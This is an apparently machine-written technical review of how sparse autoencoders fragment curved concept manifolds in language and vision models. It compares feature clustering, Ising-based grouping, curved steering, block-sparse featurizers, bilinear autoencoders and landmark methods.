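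Local features can also mislead people about what a model represents. Someone who looks for one feature that grows steadily with line position may find none and conclude that the model doesn't count characters. Someone who monitors only the feature for 35 to 55 characters will miss the concept everywhere else on the line. Someone who counts features may infer ten unrelated concepts where the model represents one.

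The ten line-position features became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues wrote test data with known positions and plotted each feature's activation against position. A researcher can repeat this with little effort for any variable that is easy to measure, but first has to suspect that the model represents it.

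## Reassembling the manifold from groups of features

Grouping an SAE's features automatically would let researchers find concepts they did not already suspect. They have tried grouping features by how similar their decoder directions are and by when they are active. Both methods have recovered known concepts from real SAEs, although a person still had to recognise the shapes. The angle calculations, the time-of-day example and the single-feature steering example below are original, not published results.

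### Clustering features by direction

Engels and colleagues introduced clustering by direction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The method depends on tiling: if a sparsity penalty leads an SAE to spread many features around a circle, neighbouring features will have similar decoder directions. It works as follows:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions, and put similar features into one cluster.
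2. Run activations through the SAE, set every feature outside the cluster to zero, and decode. Skip any activation for which the whole cluster is inactive.
3. Plot the reconstructed points along their leading principal components, and look for a shape that needs more than one dimension.

On artificial data with circles in two perpendicular planes, the clusters matched the planes exactly, and decoding recovered both circles almost perfectly. But each data point lay on only one circle, whereas an activation in a language model combines many concepts.

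In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 features at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by hand. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. Days and months appeared again, but no other cluster was obviously interesting and clearly multidimensional.

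The Mistral circles also contained values nobody had looked for. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and those for "winter" between December and January.

### Checking that a cluster needs two dimensions

A two-dimensional plot can also show two separate one-dimensional concepts. Latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they vary more or less independently. Dog breeds might occupy several dimensions, but a dog usually has only one breed. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes separates it into parts that vary independently or parts that don't occur together.

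They turned the definition into two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one axis gives about the other, over all rotations. It is high for a circle, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. It is high if one axis is often inactive, and low for a circle.

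When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The scores can therefore produce a useful shortlist, but the researchers had already found these circles by eye. They are also unsure whether the other high-scoring clusters represent concepts they failed to interpret.

### Circles in weekday and month arithmetic

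Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by prompting them with phrases such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired every starting day or month with every duration up to a full cycle, giving 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
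| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as random guessing, even though it has circles for both concepts. A model can therefore have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it.

In the other two models, they changed the activation at the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to a circle, moved the point to a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting value that later layers use for this task.

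That experiment used labelled prompts to find the plane. For weekdays in Mistral, Engels and colleagues also tried the plane from the SAE cluster. They measured success by how far the new answer's logit, the model's raw score for a possible next token, exceeded the original answer's. At layer 8, the average lead was 2.58 with the labelled plane (typically making the new answer about 13 times as likely as the original) and 2.01 with the SAE plane (about 7 times). When they applied the layer-8 planes at layer 6, the labelled plane had almost no effect, but the SAE plane still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32.

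This is the most direct evidence that a group of SAE features can recover a curve that a model uses. However, it covers one concept in one model, and the intervention tests the plane that the features span rather than the activations the SAE assigns to them. Engels and colleagues also picked the plane by looking at plots. The SAE found the plane without labels, but the intervention needed the names of the days to place each day on the circle.

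They also checked whether activations can fall between the days on the weekday circle. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This is evidence against a representation with only seven fixed states, though two times of day are too few to show whether the activation moves smoothly.

### What clustering by direction can miss

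Clustering by direction works best when an SAE covers a concept with fairly closely spaced features. Suppose seven directions, one for each day of the week, lie evenly around a circle centred on $b$. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so they stay linked. Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, but the chain of days between them keeps them in the same cluster.

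With five directions, the similarity between neighbours falls to 0.31 and every link disappears. The compact code with features pointing east, north, west and south also fails, because neighbouring features are perpendicular. The method can therefore miss the groups that capture a manifold best. It works better when the circle lies to one side of $b$, because all the directions then share a component. Such an offset may have helped in GPT-2, where the leading component of each cluster measured the concept's intensity and the shape was more like a cone than a flat circle.

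On an open curve, features at opposite ends may be connected only through the features between them, so one gap can split the group. Years pose a different problem, because there is no reason to expect the decade features and the final-digit features to have similar directions.

Lowering the cut-off helps only up to a point. When Engels and colleagues varied it in Mistral, the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide middle range. Below that range, all the features merged into one cluster, and above it, each feature formed its own cluster.

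### Grouping features by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues ignore the decoder directions and look for features whose activity is related. They first replace each feature's activation with $s_i = +1$ if the feature is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't. Then they fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets and neuroscientists later used for groups of neurons:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

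The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, given all the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For example, features for "Monday" and "agenda" may often be active together only because both appear in office emails. If a third feature represents office emails, its couplings to the other two can account for the overlap, and the direct coupling between "Monday" and "agenda" can be zero.

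Calculating the exact probability of a pattern would require a sum over all $2^N$ possible patterns. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by using pseudo-likelihood, which asks how well the model predicts each feature from all the others:

$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{all others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}s_j)\big)}$$

This is a logistic regression for each feature, with the constraint $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million possible couplings, so the fit also needs a penalty on model complexity to avoid finding relationships in noise.

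Next, a community-detection algorithm groups features that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues apply PCA to each group's activations and keep the group if a few components account for most of the variation.

### How the signs reveal the arrangement

For a group $G$, Bhalla and colleagues define the signed cohesion as the average sign of its couplings:

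$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in G}} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ij})$$

A small group with a value near $+1$ captures the manifold, because its features are active together. In a large group, a value near $-1$ indicates shattering, while a value in between indicates dilution.

In a hypothetical set of 1,200 inputs, 120 mention a time of day, with ten in each of twelve two-hour slots, and the model represents time of day as a circle. An SAE could capture the circle with three features that are active at every hour. It could also shatter the circle into twelve features, one per slot, or dilute it among twelve features that are each active for four neighbouring slots. The table treats each pair of features separately, whereas a full Ising fit would also adjust for the other features.

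| Arrangement | Inputs on which each feature is active | Inputs shared by a pair | Shared inputs expected for unrelated features | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, 3 features | 120 | 120 | 12 | +1 |
| Shattering, 12 features | 10 | 0 | 0.08 | −1 |
| Dilution, 12 features | 40 | 30, 20 or 10 for nearby features, otherwise 0 | 1.3 | +0.09 |

Capture is easy to detect because the features share 120 inputs, far more than the 12 expected by chance. Shattering is much harder to detect because, although the features never overlap, two unrelated features this rare would probably not overlap in 1,200 inputs either. Ten chance overlaps would be expected only after 144,000 inputs. For features that are active on one token in 10,000, it would take a billion tokens, twice as many as Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs. A general feature for "time of day" would help, because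 one could then compare the narrower features within the inputs that activate it.

The PCA check can also reject a shattered group. If exactly one of the twelve features is active at a time, always with about the same strength, their activations vary equally along eleven dimensions, so no small set of components stands out, even though the decoded points lie on a circle in a plane. Applying PCA to the decoded points instead would avoid this problem.

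Dilution causes trouble at an earlier step. Bhalla and colleagues expect clear communities to form under capture and shattering, but not under dilution. They think trained SAEs usually represent manifolds through dilution, so they consider the PCA check necessary on real models.

### How well the groups match known concepts

On the artificial mixtures of 48 manifolds, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding through the groups recovered the shapes of all eight types. Each manifold appeared in one in twelve mixtures, so the method had many more examples of each than ordinary text provides for most concepts.

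For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two features belong together:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | directions | did not recover the groups |
| Pearson correlation | strengths of activation | did not recover the groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint activity relative to chance | less clear than the best two |
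| Conditional co-activation | how often one feature is active when the other is | among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | joint activity after accounting for other features | among the clearest |

The comparison used three features each for colours, days and temperature. Only nine of the 36 possible pairs belong to the same concept, so this is a very small test. It was also probably biased against decoder similarity, because the step-by-step selection that Bhalla and colleagues use for the restricted R² favours features with different directions.

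The Ising model didn't clearly outperform conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to calculate. Conditional co-activation can't recognise a shattered group, because features that exclude each other look the same as unrelated rare ones. Its success suggests that the chosen features were often active together.

In a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features and a sparsity budget of 64, the full procedure found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not been looking for, which represents a scale of uncertainty in scientific writing, from precise measurements to large errors. They present it as a hypothesis generated by the method. They didn't intervene on it, so it isn't clear whether the model uses this scale. They also didn't report how many of the groups had no recognisable meaning, which makes it hard to judge how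 often the method works.

The feature labels in a group can together suggest a scale, though each describes only part of it. In Goodfire's temperature example, one feature is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another concerns extreme heat.

Even with the right group, the SAE's own activations may not show the manifold best. Bhalla and colleagues plotted days and colours using three chosen features for each. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the features' decoder directions recovered the shape more faithfully than using the SAE's partial reconstructions or using the feature activations as coordinates. The decoder directions can therefore span the right space even if the encoder places points in it inaccurately.

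Features that respond to several concepts are a more serious problem. If one feature is active for both certain colours and certain temperatures, it can connect two groups that should be separate. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call grouping after training unreliable and "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire also doubts that it is the most efficient approach and is developing SAEs designed to find manifolds directly.

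### Why changing one feature can miss the target

Researchers often want to steer a model, which means changing its activations to change its output. Suppose seven weekday features lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the current activation represents Monday. To steer toward Thursday, a researcher might raise the Thursday feature from 0 to 1 and leave the Monday feature at 1. The two directions are nearly opposite, so they mostly cancel. The resulting activation is less than half as far from the centre as the activation for a real day, and points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

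Turning Thursday up to 3 brings the angle within 12 degrees of the target but puts the point more than twice as far from the centre as it should be. Turning Monday off and setting Thursday to 1 would put the point exactly on the target. Accurate steering is therefore possible despite tiling, but it requires knowing which features belong to the group and changing them together.

Leaving the manifold isn't always harmful either. Engels and colleagues moved activations in Mistral to many points inside and outside the weekday circle, up to twice its radius, and recorded which day had the highest logit. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. If so, being too far from the centre may matter much less than being at the wrong angle. They compared only the days with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether unrelated words became more likely.

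### Steering along curves

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of curved and straight paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for each answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then moved between values along the curve or in a straight line. At each of 50 points on each path, they replaced the model's activation with that point and recorded the model's output.

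Along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it often jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day, month, letter or age.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve through the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it along each path. They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that produce a path of normal outputs without requiring the activations to follow the original curve. The last two columns show how closely the path found by that search and a straight line each matched the original curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

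| Concept | Output deviation, straight path | Output deviation, curved path | Match to the curve, reverse search | Match to the curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the curved path reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8. The reverse search is especially good evidence that the shape matters, because it started from the outputs and still came closer to the curve than a straight line did. The match for ages was much weaker.

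The curved path has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with curvature, because it passes through the average for every value along the way, while the straight line uses only the two ends. A path of short straight steps through the same averages would be a fairer baseline, and Bhalla and colleagues' centroid steering produced smooth changes with such steps in the same model. Both paths end at the same activation, so the choice of path matters for reaching the values in between, but not for simply changing Monday to Thursday.

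In a related experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the right average and spread. They then moved its activations for an average of 300 halfway towards those for 700. Moving them in a straight line shifted the predicted average as intended but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving them along a fitted curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

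Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish neighbouring averages. A probe that worked on one part of the curve became less accurate farther along it. A single direction can therefore be useful locally without representing the whole range.

### Does curvature explain weak SAE steering?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with one SAE feature is often weak or unreliable because it pushes activations off a curved manifold. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by steering with single features. Wurgaft's and Sarfati's experiments don't test it either, because their straight paths join two averages instead of following an SAE feature. Steering with a single feature might work worse than following such a path, because the feature represents only part of a concept, or better if the change is small.

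An SAE feature might also steer badly for reasons that don't require curved manifolds. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers calculate from examples with and without a certain behaviour. Steering worked better when the activations from the two sets of examples were further apart, even after controlling for other likely causes. Similarly, an SAE feature might steer badly because it separates the relevant cases badly.

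A model may also be unusually sensitive to changes in certain directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour responded to small changes in a steering vector. In three model families, pushing along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the condition. Here, curvature describes the model's response to steering, not the shape of a concept's manifold, so a concept represented along a straight line could have the same problem.

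One could test how much the manifold's shape matters by steering the same concept with a single feature, with the feature's whole group, and along a fitted curve, keeping the size of the change the same. Temperature would be a useful control because Bhalla and colleagues list its shape as a line. If single features were just as weak for temperature as for weekdays, curvature probably wouldn't explain the weakness.

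## Comparisons with methods built for multidimensional or curved features

Suppose an SAE spreads a manifold over ten features, and another method recovers it as a single unit with the same accuracy. If both methods also store the same number of directions, use the same number of active values on each input and get the same amount of training, then the fragmentation comes from the SAE and not from the language model. Few published comparisons match all three. The best evidence comes from block-sparse featurizers, which recover known manifolds from artificial mixtures much better than SAEs do, but their main tests on real networks use vision models. The calculations below for circles, dimensions and bits are original to this report.

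### What a single unit can detect

An encoder's form limits the shapes that one unit can detect. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that a ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Any half-space that contains a whole circle also contains the circle's centre. So no ReLU feature can be active all the way round a circle centred on $b$ but inactive at $b$, where the concept is absent. This limit also applies to the exact three-feature code for the circle, because all three features are active at the centre, where they cancel out.

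Other encoders have differently shaped boundaries:

| Method | When a unit is active | Part of a circle that one unit covers |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or JumpReLU SAE | its dot product with $x$ exceeds a threshold | usually one arc |
| TopK SAE | its dot product is among the $K$ largest | usually one arc |
| Block-sparse featurizer | the length of its block's code is among the $K$ largest | the whole circle |
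| Bilinear autoencoder, simple unit | its squared dot product is large | two opposite arcs |
| Bilinear autoencoder, composite unit | a weighted sum of squared dot products is large | the whole circle |
| Mixture of factor analysers | $x$ lies near its flat patch | one arc, or the whole circle if the patch is two-dimensional |
| Distance-based SAE | $x$ lies near its landmark point | one arc |

### Switching whole blocks on and off

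Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into $M$ blocks of $q$ directions each, and the directions in a block switch on and off together. With $b$ subtracted from $x$, the ideal code minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_{g=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{q} z_{gj}\,v_{gj}\Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks})$$

An active block incurs the same penalty however many of its directions it uses. An SAE counts each active feature separately, so representing a circle with two features uses twice as much of the sparsity budget as tiling it with features that activate one at a time. Fel and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect an SAE with a tight budget to tile a curved concept.

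They derive the objective from a statistical model in which each block is active with a small probability $\pi$. The code of an active block is equally likely to lie anywhere in a $q$-dimensional ball of volume $V$. If the activation also contains Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises the expression above with

$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big)$$

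so rarer concepts need to explain more of the activation before it is worth using a block for them.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations:

- The vanilla version has a separate linear encoder and decoder and keeps the $K$ blocks whose codes have the greatest length.
- The Grassmannian version makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with one learned scale factor.
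- The group lasso version shortens every block's code by a learned threshold, drops the blocks that reach zero, and penalises the total length of the codes.

None of them uses ReLU, so activations can be negative. This lets a block of two perpendicular directions reconstruct a circle centred on $b$ exactly, with activations $\cos t$ and $\sin t$. The code has length 1 at every angle, so the block is always active on the circle. The code's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the circle.

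The method assumes that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of at most $q$ dimensions, but it makes no assumption about the manifold's shape within that subspace. A researcher still has to plot a block's codes to see whether they form a circle or a filled disk, or represent two linear concepts that often occur together.

### Recovering known manifolds from mixtures

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data much like the mixtures Bhalla and colleagues used. They placed 128 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved or two-dimensional shapes. They then summed points from four manifolds at a time. The manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to about 237, more than the 128 available, so these data are in superposition, unlike the earlier mixtures.

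To score a method, the researchers matched each manifold to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the manifold's contribution that block reconstructed on its own. An SAE has no blocks, so they used its *n* best-fitting features, where *n* is the manifold's embedding dimension. In Goodfire's summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe this choice as an advantage for the SAE.

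The test also included two other methods with multidimensional units. SMixAE sends each activation to a few small sub-networks, and a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) covers the data with flat patches. Fel and colleagues modified both to make them more like block-sparse featurizers.

| Method | Mean R² for one manifold | Mean R² after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse, three versions | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
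| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

A calculation that used the true subspaces scored 0.99, which is about the best possible.

The SAE's low score is better evidence of fragmentation than the restricted R² in the earlier experiments. The SAE here is the vanilla version with $q = 1$, so its activations can be negative, and two features could have reconstructed a circle exactly. A compact solution would have scored well, but training didn't produce one.

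The comparison is less even than the summary suggests. The best vanilla setting used blocks of four directions, while the SAE could use only one to three features, depending on the manifold. That vanilla setting had 1,024 directions and 16 active values, although an average mixture needs only about 7.4 dimensions. The researchers ran each method at its own best setting but didn't match the resources the methods used. They also chose these settings by scoring against the true manifolds, which isn't possible with a real network.

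The average also doesn't show which manifolds the SAE failed on. One feature is enough for a line segment, so an SAE should do well on the half of the manifolds that are line segments. If it scored 0.9 on those, its average on the rest would be 0.16. But it may have done poorly on the line segments too, in which case curvature and extra dimensions would explain less of the gap.

The data are sums of points from low-dimensional subspaces, as the block-sparse method assumes. The test shows that SAEs can fragment manifolds that another method keeps whole, but not that real networks contain such sums.

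### Counting bits instead of features

Fel and colleagues took real activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that computes an activation of 768 numbers for each patch of an image. They trained each version with 96 settings, using up to 32,768 blocks and block sizes from 1 to 32. Reconstruction improved as blocks got larger, but larger blocks also provided more directions and active values. With 32,768 blocks and 64 active, a block size of 4 gives 131,072 directions and 256 active values, while an SAE with the same settings has 32,768 directions and 64 active values. The improvement was also smaller in wide dictionaries.

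Fel and colleagues therefore compared description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. The total includes bits for identifying the active blocks, for their codes, for the remaining error and for a share of the dictionary. To choose the accuracy, they degraded DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected when at least 80 percent of the variance remained, while depth estimation needed about 90 percent.

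Identifying the active units is where blocks save most. An SAE that uses 64 of 32,768 features needs

$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}768}{64} \approx 664 \text{ bits}$$

to identify them. Grouping the same directions into 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, reduces this to about 164 bits. The number of directions and active values is the same in both cases. But the block code can't combine directions freely, so it saves bits overall only if its error doesn't grow too much.

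With the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. This supports the idea that DINOv3's concepts are multidimensional, although the single-direction case is an SAE with tied encoder and decoder weights, which is more restricted than an ordinary SAE. With the vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three, so an SAE was best in some settings. Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of moderate blocks more than any particular size, because the differences near the optimum were small.

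Researchers must choose a single block size for all concepts before training. A block can leave some of its dimensions unused, so a larger size is safer. Fel and colleagues found that blocks with up to 16 directions had an average stable rank of two to four, and concluded that DINOv3's concepts are on average about three-dimensional. But stable rank gives little weight to low-variance directions. When they measured effective rank instead, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of their 16 directions (60 to 66 percent). The estimate of three dimensions therefore describes the dominant variation in a block and may miss small bends that matter for a concept's exact shape.

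### Vision models and the missing language test

The clearest example of a single block replacing many features comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, and SAE features that detect curves at the angles in between. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 and found one block that was active for curves at every angle.

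As a curve rotated once, the block's output went once around a main loop, and two and three times around smaller loops in other planes. These three components accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the output's variance. The two smaller ones are probably real, because random noise of the same strength produced almost none of either. Each component fills a plane, so capturing 89 percent of the manifold's variance takes at least six dimensions, and a three-dimensional block would have been too small.

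This is good evidence that the network represents angle continuously and that the separate detectors each capture part of one manifold. But Fel and colleagues didn't compare the block with a group of SAE features that had the same number of directions. The block also simplified the manifold somewhat. In the network's response, the basic loop accounted for only 44 percent of the variance, and the smaller loops were more prominent than in the block.

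For DINOv3, they rendered twelve 3D objects with the sun in different positions and found one block that tracked brightness and another that tracked the amount of shadow, whatever the object. They say an SAE would split lighting into many features, but they don't report testing one on these images. The length of the brightness block's code, a single number, tracked brightness closely, so this result is little evidence about whether lighting needs several dimensions.

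They also steered Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, by moving within a block for pretzels. The generated pretzels varied in shape but remained recognisable, which shows that the block contains useful variation. However, they did not quantitatively compare this with SAE steering.

These comparisons don't directly test the weekdays or years in a language model. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly, because concepts there may be hierarchical or change over time. For a fair test, researchers could train an SAE with 32,768 features and 64 active on Llama-3.1-8B, along with a vanilla featurizer with 8,192 blocks of four directions each and 16 active blocks. Both would have the same number of directions and active values. If one block reconstructed the weekdays as well as a dozen SAE features did, that would be strong evidence that the SAE caused the fragmentation.

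Other work has started to extend the method. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with SAEs in models that control robots, and trains the SAEs on many more activations than before to make them stronger baselines. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images to guide what each block learns, because a block of directions can be good for reconstruction without having a clear meaning as a group.

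### Bilinear autoencoders and curved boundaries

Bilinear autoencoders make the unit itself curved. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply two dot products to get each activation:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

The autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the numbers in the activation $x$ instead of $x$ itself. The decoder is linear in those products, and so quadratic in $x$.

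A Llama-3.1-8B activation has nearly 17 million pairwise products. Dooms and Gauderis avoid calculating them individually by rewriting the squared error as

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\,(l_i \cdot l_j)(r_i \cdot r_j) \;-\; 2\sum_j f_j^2 \;+\; \|x\|^4$$

The first sum runs over pairs of units, so computing time grows with the square of the dictionary size. With 32,768 units, there are about a billion pairs. Memory grows linearly with dictionary size, as does an SAE's computing time.

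In the 2026 version, Dooms and colleagues also build composite units from weighted sums of squared dot products. If the weights are all positive, the boundary is an ellipsoid, or a cylinder if the unit ignores some directions. With weights of both signs it can be a hyperboloid. For a circle in the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$, the composite unit

$$(u_1 \cdot x)^2 + (u_2 \cdot x)^2$$

equals 1 at every point on the circle and 0 at the centre. It can therefore detect the whole circle, which a ReLU feature can't do.

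However, this unit's activation is the same at every angle, so it doesn't give the position on the circle. Other quadratic units can produce $\cos 2t$ and $\sin 2t$, but these repeat every 180 degrees. If the months formed a circle centred on the origin, January and July would be opposite each other and have identical quadratic activations. Offsetting the circle at right angles to its plane removes this ambiguity, because the products of the offset and the circle's coordinates have opposite signs at opposite points. One can also recover the position by using the unit's weights to find the plane and projecting the original activations onto it, as Dooms and colleagues do in their plots.

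These plots show recognisable structures in language models, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. Researchers can find the relevant subspace from the weights alone, without first collecting examples or grouping features. But Dooms and colleagues hand-picked their three main examples from Qwen 3.5, so those don't show how often the method finds a clear shape.

They report that composite units lowered reconstruction error in language models, and that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recovered the same subspaces even though they learned different units. These results from researchers outside Goodfire are useful support for multidimensional structure in language models. But an error measured on pairwise products isn't directly comparable with an SAE's error on $x$, so we can't conclude from it that bilinear units are more compact at equal accuracy.

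Their claim that quadratic units are far more selective also needs qualification. They calculate that, for random points in 1,024 dimensions, a squared dot product exceeds 0.5 about $10^{56}$ times less often than an ordinary dot product does. But a squared dot product exceeds 0.5 only when the ordinary one is above 0.71 or below $-0.71$, so the quadratic unit is active twice as often as a ReLU feature with a threshold of 0.71.

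### Flat patches and the problem of sums

A mixture of factor analysers assumes that each activation comes from one of many regions. In region $c$, it models the activation as

$$x = \mu_c + W_c\,y + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the region's centre, $W_c$ contains a few directions, and $y$ gives the position along them. As *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) explains, many such flat regions can approximate a curved manifold. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies the method to language models, treating the directions in each region as local ways in which an activation can vary.

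Eight short line segments, each fitted to its own arc, reconstruct one circle with a mean squared error of about 0.0005. They require 16 stored vectors (a centre and a direction for each segment) and use one coordinate at a time. An SAE with 16 directions and one active feature has an error of 0.013. The segments do better because each has its own centre, while every SAE direction starts from the shared bias $b$.

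An MFA assumes that each activation belongs to a single region, which causes problems when several concepts are active together. In the artificial mixtures of Fel and colleagues, there are more than 10 million ways to choose four manifolds from 128, before counting the positions on each. An MFA can assign partial weights to several regions, but these weights represent uncertainty about which region is correct, so the reconstruction averages the regions instead of adding separate concepts together.

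Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the directions the MFA had learned but changing how it combined them. They selected several well-fitting subspaces and found the best sum of points from them. This change, in some cases followed by brief further training, raised the mean R² from 0.38 to 0.88. The MFA had therefore found useful subspaces even though its own reconstructions were poor. The modified procedure no longer matches the probability model used to train the MFA, so they present it only as a practical shortcut.

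### Why landmarks can't separate two circles

Distance-based SAEs, such as SpaDE (Hindupur, Lubana, Fel and Ba, 2025), replace directions with landmark points. SpaDE's activations are never negative and add up to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of landmarks.

Landmarks can preserve the shape of a single manifold well. Bhalla and colleagues require every active landmark to lie close to the manifold and every point on the manifold to have a landmark nearby. Linking neighbouring landmarks then recovers the manifold's connected parts and loops. For example, if 24 landmarks are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each is 0.26 from its nearest neighbours, and linking all pairs closer than 0.3 produces a ring.

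Now return to the two circles in perpendicular planes that are active together:

$$x = (\cos s,\ \sin s,\ \cos t,\ \sin t)$$

When each data point combines a position on each of two circles, a landmark close to the data fixes both positions, so covering eight positions on each circle takes 64 landmarks. Every landmark also includes a point on the second circle, which puts it at least a distance of 1 from the first, so no selection of landmarks isolates the first circle. Linking neighbouring landmarks would reveal the torus that the two circles form together.

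Averaging also causes errors between distant landmarks. Halfway between the landmarks for $s = t = 0$ and $s = t = 90$ degrees, each circle's contribution has a length of only 0.71 instead of 1. The number of landmarks also grows exponentially with the number of circles. Five circles with eight positions each need $8^5 = 32{,}768$ landmarks, which is as many as the features in Bhalla and colleagues' smaller SAEs, although 20 SAE features could reconstruct all five circles exactly.

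Bhalla and colleagues conclude that landmark methods can't recover the separate manifolds in a mixture, but their proof requires the landmarks to lie close to the combined data. If landmarks can lie elsewhere, one can put a landmark at twice the desired point on the first circle and another at twice the desired point on the second. Their average is exactly $x$. Four landmarks in each plane, at a distance of $2\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, are enough for every position on both circles. Requiring activations to add up to 1 therefore doesn't rule out separation. Their proof applies to landmarks that serve as samples of the data, a property that also makes landmarks easy to interpret.

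The results on Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this difficulty. SpaDE explained about 62 percent of the variance and the MFA about 55 percent, while every standard SAE explained at least 84 percent. Language activations probably combine many concepts, which would hurt both methods. But Bhalla and colleagues' list of settings omits the dictionary size and sparsity for both, so it's unclear whether they had comparable resources. At least two of the Llama study's researchers, Fel and Lubana, knew SpaDE well because they had helped develop it. Because accuracy differed so much, the comparison can't show which method represents a given manifold most compactly.

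### Matching pursuit with ordinary directions

Matching-pursuit SAEs keep an ordinary SAE's linear directions and change only the encoder. Costa and colleagues introduced them in 2025 to learn hierarchical concepts. The encoder selects directions one at a time, like the idealised decoder in the subspace recovery theorem. A direct implementation with 64 active features needs 64 rounds of comparison with the dictionary, while a standard encoder needs one.

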